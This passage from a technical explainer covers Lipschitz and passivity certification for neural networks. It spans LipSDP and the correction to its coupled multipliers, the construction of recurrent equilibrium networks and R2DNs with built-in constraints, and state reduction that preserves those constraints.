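proves incremental passivity, and subtracting ½Δy² from both sides leaves ½(Δw₁ + Δw₂)² as the remainder, which proves strict output passivity with ρ = ½. The true values are ν = 1 and ρ = 1. No positive ν is provable for g, because both slopes could be zero. If we replace the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, whose slopes lie between 0.1 and 1, the same method proves ν = 0.2.

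### LipSDP and its correction

If we choose the Lipschitz target and minimise L², we get LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that for fixed weights the condition is jointly convex in the multipliers and L². A solver can therefore find the smallest bound that this kind of proof allows.

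The 2019 paper offered three variants, which trade accuracy against the number of unknowns. One has a single multiplier per layer and another has one per neuron. The third, meant to be the most accurate, also coupled pairs of neurons. For neurons i and j it added a non-negative multiple of

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)[(Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)],

on the assumption that this expression is never negative. The assumption is wrong, as *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) showed with a counterexample that needs only two ReLUs. Take the input vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1). Both neurons receive a change of 1. The first neuron's output goes from 0 to 1 and the second neuron's output stays at 0, so Δw₁ − Δw₂ = 1 while Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. The expression equals 1·(0 − 1) = −1.

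This error can produce false bounds. In the network f above, both neurons receive the same change Δu, so the coupled inequality reduces to −Δy² ≥ 0, which holds only if Δy is always zero. With the coupled multiplier, the LMI therefore gives a Lipschitz bound of 0 for f, although f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The 2020 paper also includes a trained network that approximates a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The coupled variant fails to give an upper bound on that constant.

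The mistake is easy to make because the coupled inequality is true for a single run. If two neurons have the same activation function, (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) are two points on one graph, and the slope between them lies in [0, 1]. Differences between two runs don't lie on any such graph, because two neurons can receive the same Δv and produce different Δw if one starts on the flat part of the ReLU and the other on the steep part.

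Revay and colleagues leave coupled multipliers out of their recurrent equilibrium networks because an incremental proof can't use them. Repeated activation functions allow these richer multipliers in a proof that signals stay bounded, but in an incremental proof each neuron's Δw depends on the value of its own v.

The correction is to use only a diagonal matrix of multipliers, with one non-negative number per neuron. The other two variants already had this form, so the error did not affect them. An older LipSDP bound may be below the true Lipschitz constant if it came from the coupled variant.

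### All the constraints that hold for a layer of ReLUs

Diagonal multipliers are valid, but other valid inequalities might give better bounds. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic inequality that the differences across a layer of n ReLUs satisfy.

Each of the n ReLUs is either active or inactive in each of the two runs, which gives 4ⁿ patterns. Within one pattern, Δv and Δw are linear functions of the absolute values of the neuron inputs in the two runs. A proposed inequality then requires a quadratic form in 2n variables to be non-negative whenever all the variables are non-negative. A matrix whose quadratic form has this property is called copositive. Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness because the form may be negative at vectors with entries of mixed sign. The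 inequality is valid exactly when its matrix is copositive for all 4ⁿ patterns.

This test requires too much computation for real networks, because the number of patterns grows exponentially and checking copositivity is itself co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace the test with a sufficient condition, that the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. The condition is also necessary for matrices up to 4×4, but in the incremental case a 4×4 matrix covers only two ReLUs.

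Diagonal multipliers do not give all the valid incremental constraints, contrary to an initial conjecture. A network with three ReLUs is a counterexample. Diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 for it, while the complete set gave 1.1817, which matched the largest ratio found by random sampling. This is also the norm of the linear map that the network computes when all three ReLUs are active. So in this case the diagonal proof lost accuracy even though the slope intervals were good enough for an exact answer.

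Coupled inequalities are not all false, either. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that any two ReLUs satisfy

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do Δw₁ and Δw₂, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, Δw₁Δw₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². For the three-ReLU network, adding this family to the diagonal multipliers did not improve the bound.

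Even the complete set can't reduce the bound of 2 for g. For any positive Δv and any k between 0 and 1, the inputs kΔv and −(1 − k)Δv differ by Δv, and their ReLU outputs differ by kΔv. We can choose such inputs for each neuron separately, so every combination of slopes in [0, 1] occurs for some pair of inputs to the layer. A valid constraint on differences must permit all these combinations, including the one in which both neurons of g have slope 1. Better multipliers can make fuller use of the slope intervals, but excluding a combination of slopes requires information about which values the neurons' inputs can take.

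### Narrower slopes on a region

The local version by Hashemi and colleagues restricts the network's input to a box and computes, for each neuron, an interval [l, h] that contains its input v. The biases now affect the result because they shift these intervals.

For the first layer, the algorithm uses interval arithmetic. The midpoint of the interval is W₀ times the centre of the box, plus the bias, and the half-width is |W₀| times the half-widths of the box, where |W₀| contains the absolute values of the weights. For each later layer, the algorithm bounds every activation function above and below with straight lines on its interval. To get an upper limit on the next layer's input, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The opposite choice gives the lower limit.

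These intervals are usually wider than the true ranges. A wider interval only adds slopes that the proof must cover, so the bound becomes looser but remains valid.

The narrower intervals give narrower slope restrictions. For a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2, the slope lies between about 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. For a ReLU, the slope is exactly 1 if the interval lies above zero and exactly 0 if it lies below zero. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the slope bounds remain 0 and 1. When the slope is known exactly, the neuron's inequality becomes an equation, and Hashemi and colleagues let its multiplier have either sign.

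Both ReLUs of f are active on the region from u = 2 to u = 3, and f is constant there, so the local proof's bound of 0 is correct. On the region from 1 to 2, the first ReLU of g has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. The LMI can then certify any bound above 1, with multipliers that grow as the bound approaches 1.

On the region from −1 to 1, however, both intervals contain zero and the bound for g is 2 again. Cutting the region at u = 0 fixes this. Each half has a bound of 1, and if two inputs lie in different halves, the change in g from the first input to 0 and the change from 0 to the second add up to at most |Δu|. So the bound of 1 holds on the whole region.

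Cutting works here because there are only two pieces, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ activity patterns. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists branch-and-bound, which does this cutting systematically, among the exact methods that need exponential time. It also notes that the propagated intervals become uninformative on large regions. The local proof is therefore most useful for small perturbations around a known input.

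### Chaining the layers together

LipSDP's LMI uses one large matrix for all the neurons. Most of the matrix's entries are zero, because each layer's inequalities involve only that layer and the one before it. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) uses this sparsity to split the LMI into one smaller condition per layer.

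They assign a symmetric matrix Xₖ to the output of each layer and measure differences there by ΔᵀXₖΔ. The chain starts with X₀ = L²I at the input and ends with the identity at the output. If no layer increases the measured difference, then

L²|Δu|² ≥ Δx₁ᵀX₁Δx₁ ≥ Δx₂ᵀX₂Δx₂ ≥ … ≥ |Δy|²,

where xₖ is the output of layer k, and L is a Lipschitz bound for the network. For a layer with weights W, followed by activation functions with slopes in [0, 1], the condition is

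[[Xₖ₋₁, −WᵀΛ], [−ΛW, 2Λ − Xₖ]] ⪰ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. If we multiply this matrix on both sides by the layer's input and output differences, we find that the measured difference falls by at least the layer's share of Γ, which is never negative. A linear layer without activation functions needs only Xₖ₋₁ ⪰ WᵀXₖW.

The network f shows why the Xₖ must be matrices and not just numbers. Its output weights (1, −1) require X₁ ⪰ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. If we set X₁ equal to this matrix, with Λ = I, the first layer's condition holds for L = 1. If X₁ must be a multiple of the identity, the smallest choice is 2I, and the best L is 2, the same as the product bound. A multiple of the identity measures changes in the two neurons the same way in every direction, while the matrix [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] assigns size zero to an equal change in both, which is correct because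 the output subtracts one from the other.

Splitting the LMI loses no accuracy for fully connected networks. Pauli and colleagues prove that whenever the large LipSDP condition holds for some L, matrices Xₖ exist that make every layer's condition hold for the same L. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes ECLipsE, another method that works through the layers one at a time.

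The same chain can include other kinds of layer as long as each has its own condition. For average pooling, which replaces a patch of an image by its mean, the condition Xₖ₋₁ ⪰ μ²Xₖ is enough, where μ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Maximum pooling also needs both matrices to be diagonal. Convolutional layers use the same matrix at every position of the image, which saves much computation but excludes some proofs. A residual layer, which adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork, needs one larger condition that also covers the subnetwork. Pauli and colleagues note that the chain would give the exact Lipschitz constant if arbitrary functions could replace the quadratic expressions ΔᵀXₖΔ. Searching over all such functions is infeasible, so they keep the quadratic expressions and accept a bound that may not be exact.

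A chain of this form suits Lipschitz bounds because the input and output appear in separate terms. The passivity condition contains the term ΔuᵀΔy, which multiplies the difference at the first layer by the difference at the last, so a layer-by-layer proof would have to carry Δu through the whole chain.

### Networks with memory

A recurrent network applies the same update at every time step, so a single matrix P can replace all the Xₖ. P defines the storage function V = ΔxᵀPΔx, where x is now the network's state.

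Leaving out the biases, which cancel, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ
vₜ = C₁xₜ + D₁₁wₜ + D₁₂uₜ
yₜ = C₂xₜ + D₂₁wₜ + D₂₂uₜ

with wₜ = σ(vₜ), where σ applies the activation function to each entry. Let sₜ be the term for time t in the sum of the incremental IQC, and let Γₜ be the weighted sum of neuron inequalities at time t. We look for a positive definite P and positive multipliers such that

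sₜ − (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) − Γₜ > 0

whenever Δxₜ, Δwₜ and Δuₜ are not all zero. Substituting the three equations turns the left side into a quadratic form in these differences, and the requirement is that its matrix be positive definite. For fixed weights this is an LMI in P and the multipliers, and it is the condition in Proposition 1 of Revay and colleagues.

Rearranging gives Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ ≤ sₜ − Γₜ ≤ sₜ, since Γₜ ≥ 0. Summing over the steps from 0 to T, as for the small system in the first section, gives

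Σ sₜ ≥ −(a − b)ᵀP(a − b).

This is the incremental IQC, with d(a, b) = (a − b)ᵀP(a − b).

The appendix to Revay and colleagues' paper has a sign error here. They bound Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ − sₜ by Γₜ and then claim that Γₜ ≤ 0, which contradicts their neuron inequality, Γₜ ≥ 0. Expanding the LMI shows that the bound should be −Γₜ. The proposition is still correct, and so is the matching claim about contraction, where the same correction gives Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ < −Γₜ ≤ 0 for two different states with equal inputs.

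When D₁₁ is not zero, the neurons at one time step feed into each other, and wₜ is defined by an equation that might have no solution or several. If the LMI holds, the equation has exactly one solution, because the LMI requires 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ to be positive definite, which Revay and colleagues cite as a sufficient condition.

The small system from the first section becomes a recurrent network if we put a ReLU in its feedback path: xₜ₊₁ = ½ReLU(xₜ) + uₜ, with yₜ = xₜ. Taking P = 1, a multiplier of ½ and the target γ = 2, we get

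Δxₜ₊₁² − Δxₜ² = 2Δuₜ² − ½Δyₜ² − Δwₜ(Δxₜ − Δwₜ) − ½(Δxₜ − Δwₜ)² − (½Δwₜ − Δuₜ)².

The last three terms are never positive, so the Lipschitz bound is 2. (The left side equals sₜ − Γₜ minus two squares, so this is the borderline case of the LMI, with ≥ in place of >.) The bound is exact because, with positive inputs, the ReLU leaves the state unchanged and the system behaves like the linear one.

Memory also offers a new way to couple inequalities, since we can compare one neuron with itself at different times. Zames–Falb multipliers do this, and they were the family that proved stability for every positive gain in Megretski and Rantzer's saturation example. A simple member of the family, for a single run of one ReLU, is

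Σ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)[(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)] ≥ 0.

Each term compares two points on the same graph, so each is non-negative. Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that Zames–Falb multipliers do not in general preserve this positivity when we replace the signals with differences between two runs. The earlier counterexample also works here if we place the two neurons' values at successive times. Let the first run have v = 1 at time 0 and v = 0 at all other times, and the second have v = −1 at time 1 and v = 0 otherwise. Then Δv is 1 at times 0 and 1, while Δw is 1 at time 0 and 0 at time 1. The term at time 1 is (0 − 1)[(1 − 1) − (0 − 1)] = −1, and all the others are zero, so the sum is −1.

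The coupled multipliers in the 2019 LipSDP paper were the same kind of constraint as Zames–Falb multipliers, applied across neurons instead of across time. Vahedi Noori and colleagues list the single-run version among the valid constraints for a layer of ReLUs, as a special case of Zames–Falb multipliers, but only in their non-incremental set. An incremental proof cannot use the coupled multipliers, and a stability proof that relies on them does not by itself give a Lipschitz bound.

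## Networks built to satisfy a chosen constraint

We can impose the condition during training rather than look for a proof afterwards, but the weights then become unknowns along with the storage matrix P and the multipliers Λ. The condition for recurrent networks in the previous section was an LMI only because the weights were fixed. With the weights unknown, terms such as AᵀPA and ΛC₁ are products of unknowns, and Revay and colleagues point out that the condition is not jointly convex in the weights, P and Λ.

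Even linear systems with no neurons have this problem. Let xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ. The matrices [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [4, 0]] both take every state to zero in two steps, but their average, [[0, 2], [2, 0]], doubles the length of the state at every step. The set of stable matrices is therefore not convex.

Two earlier methods trained networks under such constraints. One alternated between subproblems, and the other used an interior point method. Both have to satisfy linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) at every iteration, which limits them to relatively small networks, according to Revay and colleagues.

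### A change of variables that restores convexity

Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation of a REN by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ:

E xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + F₁wₜ + F₂uₜ + b₁
Λ vₜ = K xₜ + K₁wₜ + K₂uₜ + b₂
yₜ = C₂xₜ + D₂₁wₜ + D₂₂uₜ + b₃

with wₜ = σ(vₜ) as before. Undoing the multiplication gives back the ordinary weights: A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹F₁, B₂ = E⁻¹F₂, C₁ = Λ⁻¹K, D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹K₁ and D₁₂ = Λ⁻¹K₂. The new form describes the same networks, but the product ΛC₁ is now a single unknown, K.

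P takes one more step. Write it as P = EᵀΠ⁻¹E, where Π is a new positive definite matrix. Since (E − Π)ᵀΠ⁻¹(E − Π) ⪰ 0, we have P ⪰ E + Eᵀ − Π, and the right side is linear in the unknowns. A REN is then contracting if

[[E + Eᵀ − Π, −Kᵀ, Fᵀ], [−K, 2Λ − K₁ − K₁ᵀ, F₁ᵀ], [F, F₁, Π]] ≻ 0,

and every entry of this matrix is linear. Replacing P by the smaller expression excludes no networks, because the two are equal when E = Π = P.

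We can safely average the two stable matrices in the new variables. P = diag(1, 20) works for the first matrix, and P = diag(20, 1) works for the second. With E = Π = P, F is [[0, 4], [0, 0]] for the first and [[0, 0], [4, 0]] for the second. Averaging gives E = 10.5I and F = [[0, 2], [2, 0]]. The resulting A = E⁻¹F is not the average of the two original matrices, and it shrinks every state to 0.19 of its length.

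For a chosen (Q, S, R), a second condition extends the first with a block for the input differences and terms that contain the three matrices. It is still convex because Q is negative semidefinite. Revay and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that every network meeting the first condition is contracting and well-posed, meaning its equations have exactly one solution at each step. Every network meeting the second condition also satisfies the incremental IQC defined by (Q, S, R).

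Theorem 2 proves that all these networks have a finite Lipschitz bound, as noted in the second section. The proof starts from a contracting network and checks the second condition using the Lipschitz matrices and a very large γ. The extra terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/γ. Because the contraction inequality is strict, it still holds with these terms added once γ is large enough. The theorem does not limit how large γ may need to be.

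### From free numbers to weights

Even when the constraint set is convex, training must keep the parameters inside it. Revay and colleagues remove this requirement with a direct parameterization, a smooth map from unconstrained real numbers to weights that satisfy the constraint. The LMI requires a symmetric matrix H to be positive definite, and XᵀX + εI is positive definite for every matrix X and every ε > 0, because zᵀ(XᵀX + εI)z = |Xz|² + ε|z|². We can therefore choose any X, set H = XᵀX + εI and recover the weights from H. The idea comes from the Burer–Monteiro method for large semidefinite programs, but avoids the equality constraints that method generally leaves.

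For the one-state system xₜ₊₁ = axₜ, X has two columns, p and r, and working backwards gives

a = 2pᵀr / (|p|² + |r|² + 2ε).

2|pᵀr| is at most |p|² + |r|², so a always lies strictly between −1 and 1. The system is therefore stable for any numbers in X.

The full algorithm for a REN with n states, q neurons and a given (Q, S, R) is as follows.

1. Construct D₂₂ so that R₀ = R + SD₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀSᵀ + D₂₂ᵀQD₂₂ is positive definite.
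2. Choose X, Y, C₂, D₂₁, F₂ and K₂ freely, and compute H = XᵀX + εI + JᵤR₀⁻¹Jᵤᵀ − JᵧQJᵧᵀ. Here Jᵧ stacks C₂ᵀ, D₂₁ᵀ and 0, while Jᵤ stacks C₂ᵀ(QD₂₂ + Sᵀ), D₂₁ᵀ(QD₂₂ + Sᵀ) − K₂ and F₂.
3. Cut H into three block rows and columns of sizes n, q and n. Set F = H₃₁, F₁ = H₃₂, Π = H₃₃, K = −H₂₁ and E = ½(H₁₁ + Π + Y − Yᵀ).
4. Write H₂₂ as D − L − Lᵀ, with D diagonal and L strictly lower triangular. Set Λ = ½D and K₁ = L.
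5. Compute the ordinary weights from E, Λ and the other matrices.

The two terms added to XᵀX + εI in step 2 are positive semidefinite because R₀ ≻ 0 and Q ⪯ 0, so H stays positive definite. If we only need contraction, we can drop these two terms and choose D₂₂ freely.

A linear system with one state, one input and one output shows what the added terms do. Take a Lipschitz bound γ and D₂₂ = 0, and write c for the output weight and f for F₂. The algorithm gives a = pᵀr/E and b = f/E, where

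E = ½(|p|² + |r|² + 2ε + c²/γ + f²/γ).

The Lipschitz constant of this system is |bc|/(1 − |a|), which equals |fc|/(E − |pᵀr|). Since c² + f² ≥ 2|fc|, E − |pᵀr| is at least |fc|/γ, so the constant is at most γ. For γ = 2, choosing p = r with |p|² = ½ and c = f = 1 gives the system from the first section, xₜ₊₁ = ½xₜ + uₜ, in the limit as ε goes to zero.

If training raises c to 10, E grows from 1 to 25.75 and the Lipschitz constant falls to about 0.40. Raising f to 10 as well brings the constant back to 2, but a drops to 0.01, so past inputs stop affecting the system almost immediately. The bound holds whatever values the optimizer chooses, but changing one free parameter changes several weights at once.

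Ordinary gradient methods such as Adam can now train the network. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a robot-control paper that uses a REN with a prescribed Lipschitz bound, notes that the guarantee holds throughout training, whether or not the optimizer converges. The training loss is still not convex in X, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best network.

The free matrix X has 2n + q rows and columns. Revay and colleagues fitted a model with n = 75 states and q = 150 neurons to vibration data from an F-16 aircraft, and X contains 90,000 of that model's about 118,000 parameters.

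Drawing X at random gives a random contracting network. Revay and colleagues do this for a controller with 50 states and 500 neurons, and then optimise only its output layer, which is a convex problem. The network stays contracting because contraction doesn't depend on C₂ or D₂₁. This method would not preserve a chosen Lipschitz bound, because both matrices enter H in step 2, and H would no longer match the weights if they changed afterwards.

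### The direct path from input to output

Step 1 of the algorithm applies the second section's test for linear maps to D₂₂. When Q is negative definite, completing the square gives

R₀ = (R − SQ⁻¹Sᵀ) + (D₂₂ + Q⁻¹Sᵀ)ᵀQ(D₂₂ + Q⁻¹Sᵀ).

The second term is never positive, so D₂₂ must stay close enough to −Q⁻¹Sᵀ. If Q is only semidefinite, Revay and colleagues first subtract a small multiple of the identity from Q.

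To reach the allowed matrices from free numbers, they use a Cayley transform. From two free square matrices X₃ and Y₃ they form

M = X₃ᵀX₃ + Y₃ − Y₃ᵀ + εI and Z = (I − M)(I + M)⁻¹.

When M is a single number it is positive, so Z lies between −1 and 1. In general, write any non-zero vector z as (I + M)s. Then Zz = (I − M)s, and |z|² − |Zz|² = 2sᵀ(M + Mᵀ)s, which is positive. So Z shortens every vector. If the numbers of inputs and outputs differ, they keep only the upper-left block of Z with the right shape, which also shortens every vector. Finally,

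D₂₂ = −Q⁻¹Sᵀ + L_Q⁻¹ZL_R,

where L_QᵀL_Q = −Q and L_RᵀL_R = R − SQ⁻¹Sᵀ. For a Lipschitz bound this reduces to D₂₂ = γZ, and for strict output passivity to D₂₂ = (I + M)⁻¹/ρ. For input passivity they skip the Cayley transform and set D₂₂ = νI + M.

D₂₂ may be zero under a Lipschitz bound, but not under either kind of passivity. For input passivity, suppose two runs agree in their states and neuron outputs at time t, and only their inputs differ. The IQC term is then 2Δuᵀ(D₂₂ − νI)Δu, while the storage rises from zero to ΔuᵀB₂ᵀPB₂Δu. The term must exceed the rise, so

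D₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀ ≻ 2νI + B₂ᵀPB₂,

and D₂₂ = 0 fails for every ν ≥ 0.

The second section showed that a discrete-time passive system can't respond only to past inputs. In a REN, the current input can reach the output directly through D₂₂ or through D₁₂, the neurons and D₂₁. But the proof must cover the case in which every neuron is on a flat part of its activation function, where only D₂₂ carries the current input to the output. The memoryless function y = ReLU(u) is passive and has D₂₂ = 0, but it meets the condition only with ⪰ in place of ≻, so it lies on the boundary of the set that the algorithm covers.

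### Solving for the neurons

A single neuron with w = ReLU(dw + b) shows why a REN with non-zero D₁₁ needs the condition for a unique solution from the previous section. When d = 2, the equation has two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1, if b = −1, and no solution if b = 1. The condition, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ ≻ 0, reduces here to d < 1, which gives exactly one solution for every b.

Repeated substitution may not find the solution even when it is unique. With d = −3 and b = 1, the solution is w = 0.25, but if we start from 0 and keep substituting w into the right side, the values alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Revay and colleagues instead use Peaceman–Rachford, an operator-splitting method they describe as reliable and efficient. Training also needs derivatives of the solution, which we can compute with the implicit function theorem by solving another linear system.

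Acyclic RENs avoid the iteration because their D₁₁ is strictly lower triangular. Each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the computer can evaluate them in order. Step 4 of the algorithm produces this form. To get a full D₁₁ instead, we choose a positive diagonal Λ and a square matrix Y₂ freely and set K₁ = Λ − ½(H₂₂ + Y₂ − Y₂ᵀ). Revay and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance between acyclic RENs and those with a full D₁₁.

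### Networks without memory

An ordinary feedforward network is an acyclic REN with no states, whose D₁₁ has the weights between successive layers just below its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The convex description can enforce these zeros directly, because K₁ = ΛD₁₁ has zeros in the same places. The direct parameterization can't easily enforce them, because it takes K₁ from H₂₂, and a free X generally makes every entry below the diagonal nonzero, which connects each neuron to all the earlier ones.

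RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, the Julia package that the first section mentioned, therefore builds its feedforward networks differently. RobustNeuralNetworks.jl's *Package Overview* calls them Lipschitz-bounded deep networks. They consist of "sandwich" layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023. Such a layer turns an input h into

h′ = √2 UᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Vh + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and UUᵀ + VVᵀ = I. A Cayley transform can produce U and V from free matrices.

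The neuron inequalities prove that the layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Let Δw be the change in the activations, and let g = VᵀΨΔw. Since UUᵀ = I − VVᵀ, we have |Δh′|² = 2|ΨΔw|² − 2|g|². Adding the neuron inequalities with the multipliers Ψ² gives |ΨΔw|² ≤ √2 gᵀΔh. Therefore

|Δh′|² ≤ 2√2 gᵀΔh − 2|g|² = |Δh|² − |Δh − √2g|² ≤ |Δh|².

A chain of these layers also has a Lipschitz bound of 1, and multiplying its output by γ gives a bound of γ. The construction applies only to Lipschitz bounds, not to general (Q, S, R) constraints.

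### The software and its computing cost

RobustNeuralNetworks.jl has four types of REN, all of them acyclic.

| Type | What the user sets | What the network satisfies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ContractingRENParams | an upper limit on the contraction rate | contraction, with a finite but unspecified Lipschitz bound |
| LipschitzRENParams | γ, or an option to learn it | contraction and the Lipschitz bound γ |
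| PassiveRENParams | ν and ρ | contraction and incremental passivity |
| GeneralRENParams | Q, S and R | contraction and the incremental IQC defined by (Q, S, R) |

The passive type originally took only ν. According to RobustNeuralNetworks.jl's *Model Parameterisations*, it now takes both ν and ρ, and their product must be less than 1/4. This limit follows from the formula for D₂₂. Requiring both kinds of passivity means Q = −2ρI, S = I and R = −2νI, so R − SQ⁻¹Sᵀ equals (1/(2ρ) − 2ν)I, which is positive only if νρ < 1/4. For a memoryless network with one input and one output, no slope satisfies the constraint if νρ exceeds 1/4, while ν = 0.1 and ρ = 2 allow slopes between about 0.14 and 0.36.

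The general type has a similar limit. With Q = −I, S = 0 and R = −I, the constraint would require −|Δy|² − |Δu|² to be non-negative, which is impossible when the inputs differ. The user must choose Q, S and R so that at least one D₂₂ is admissible.

When γ is learned, the finished network satisfies the resulting bound, but nobody chose that bound in advance. If an application needs γ = 2, γ should be fixed at 2 rather than learned.

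The package keeps the free parameters separate from the ordinary weights. It trains the free parameters and converts them to weights before running the network. Barbara and colleagues explain in their paper on the package that this conversion is the most computationally demanding part of training. It includes inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the model's dimension.

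During training, an image classifier typically runs once on each batch before its parameters change, so it needs a new conversion for every batch. In reinforcement learning, a controller may run for many steps between updates, so converting once and storing the weights is much faster than converting at every step. The loss function must include the conversion, because otherwise the loss isn't connected to the free numbers and the software returns gradients of zero. After training, one last conversion gives fixed weights, and running the network then requires no LMI or inverse of E.

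The starting values affect the network's memory. According to the documentation, sampling X at random typically gives models with short memory. This is probably because two random vectors p and r with many entries are usually almost perpendicular, which makes a close to zero in the one-state formula. Another option is to start with E, F and Π equal to the identity, which makes A close to the identity, so the memory fades slowly.

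### Replacing the equilibrium layer

Even an acyclic REN has to evaluate its neurons one after another, so it can't make full use of a graphics processor, which is fast because it does many calculations at once. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) avoid this by setting D₁₁ = 0 and replacing the layer of separate activation functions with a whole feedforward network φ whose Lipschitz bound is 1. The resulting model is the robust recurrent deep network (R2DN). The sandwich layers above are one way to build φ.

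The proof needs only one fact about φ, |Δw| ≤ |Δv|. Suppose that the linear part has a storage function V with

Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ ≤ sₜ + |Δwₜ|² − |Δvₜ|²,

where sₜ is again the IQC term at time t. The last two terms add up to at most zero, so Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ ≤ sₜ, and the whole network satisfies the incremental IQC. This argument works for any (Q, S, R) with Q negative definite.

This proof looks cruder than the REN proof because it treats φ as a single block, without a separate multiplier for each neuron. Barbara and colleagues argue that training can learn whatever rescaling a multiplier would have provided, because it adjusts the linear part and φ together.

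The direct parameterization of an R2DN covers fewer constraints than the proof. It handles contraction, alone or with a Lipschitz bound, and Barbara and colleagues leave general (Q, S, R) to future work. The general case is difficult because D₁₁ must stay at zero while the other direct paths satisfy a joint condition. For the Lipschitz case, they simplify this condition by setting D₂₂ = 0, and then D₁₂ and D₂₁ must each have a norm below √γ. The current input can still reach the output through φ, with a gain below √γ · 1 · √γ = γ. They acknowledge that setting D₂₂ = 0 may limit the model's expressiveness when γ is small. It also can't produce passive networks, because the joint condition then requires R to be positive definite, and R is zero or negative for passivity.

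Barbara and colleagues measured how long acyclic RENs and R2DNs of similar size take to run on an NVIDIA RTX 5090.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 vibration model, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| State observer, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control, per step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| MNIST digits, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
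| CIFAR-10 photographs, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

The image times are long because the networks read one pixel at a time, 784 for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was similar on most tasks. All the models compared were constrained only to be contracting, so the table does not measure the speedup for networks with a Lipschitz bound. After conversion, though, a Lipschitz R2DN has the same structure as a contracting one, so its running time should be about the same. The choice of hardware probably favours the R2DN, because evaluating neurons in order slows an ordinary processor less.

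The number of parameters in a REN's nonlinear part grows with the square of the number of neurons. An R2DN that spreads the same neurons over L layers needs only about 1/L as many parameters in that part, because it connects only neighbouring layers. φ can be a convolutional network or a transformer-like one, as long as it has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

The linear part of an R2DN still needs about n² parameters for n states. Barbara and colleagues suggest two changes that would make this number grow linearly with n. One gives X far fewer rows and adds a diagonal matrix, and the other splits the linear part into many small systems in parallel. They have not yet studied either in detail.

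### Removing states after training

A trained REN may be too large for its target device, and ordinary compression can make it violate the constraint. Shakib (2025) avoids this in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* by reusing the storage matrix P from training.

The method replaces the n-dimensional state x with a shorter vector x̂ through x = Ux̂, where U is a matrix with independent columns. After each update the new state may lie outside the set of vectors Ux̂, so the smaller network projects it back:

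x̂ₜ₊₁ = (UᵀPU)⁻¹UᵀPxₜ₊₁.

This projection maps a vector to the nearest vector of the form Ux̂, with distance measured by P, so it never increases ΔxᵀPΔx. The storage therefore rises by no more than it would without the projection. The neuron inequalities and the output equation do not change, so the smaller network satisfies the same (Q, S, R) constraint, with storage matrix UᵀPU.

The theorem holds for every U with independent columns, even one that leaves a single state. It guarantees only the constraint, so a poor choice of U can still ruin the network's accuracy. Shakib chooses U with an iterative algorithm designed to keep the linear part of the REN close to the original. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, but each iteration preserves the constraint, so it can be stopped early.

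Shakib tested it on a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and γ = 2. For the input shown, the error of the reduced network with 10 states was less than a tenth of the response. Sensitivities calculated from responses to pairs of random inputs were below 2 for every size of reduced network, as the theorem requires. The example did not use a trained network, so the accuracy figures may not apply to trained networks.

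The method leaves the number of neurons unchanged. With one input, one output and 100 neurons, cutting the states from 100 to 10 shrinks the weight matrix from 201×201 to 111×111, but the 100×100 block connecting the neurons to each other remains. In an acyclic REN, the computer has to evaluate this block in order, so removing states does little to reduce the delay that R2DNs avoid. Shakib says the method also applies to R2DNs.

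### Continuous-time and state-space models

Two papers from 2026, *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), construct contracting firing-rate networks, which are continuous-time models of interacting neurons. In one common form, the state follows dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + u). Both papers prove that W satisfies their contraction LMI exactly when it has the form

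W = 2√(1 − c) DZN − D²N².

D is a positive diagonal matrix, N is positive definite, Z never lengthens a vector, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the contraction rate.

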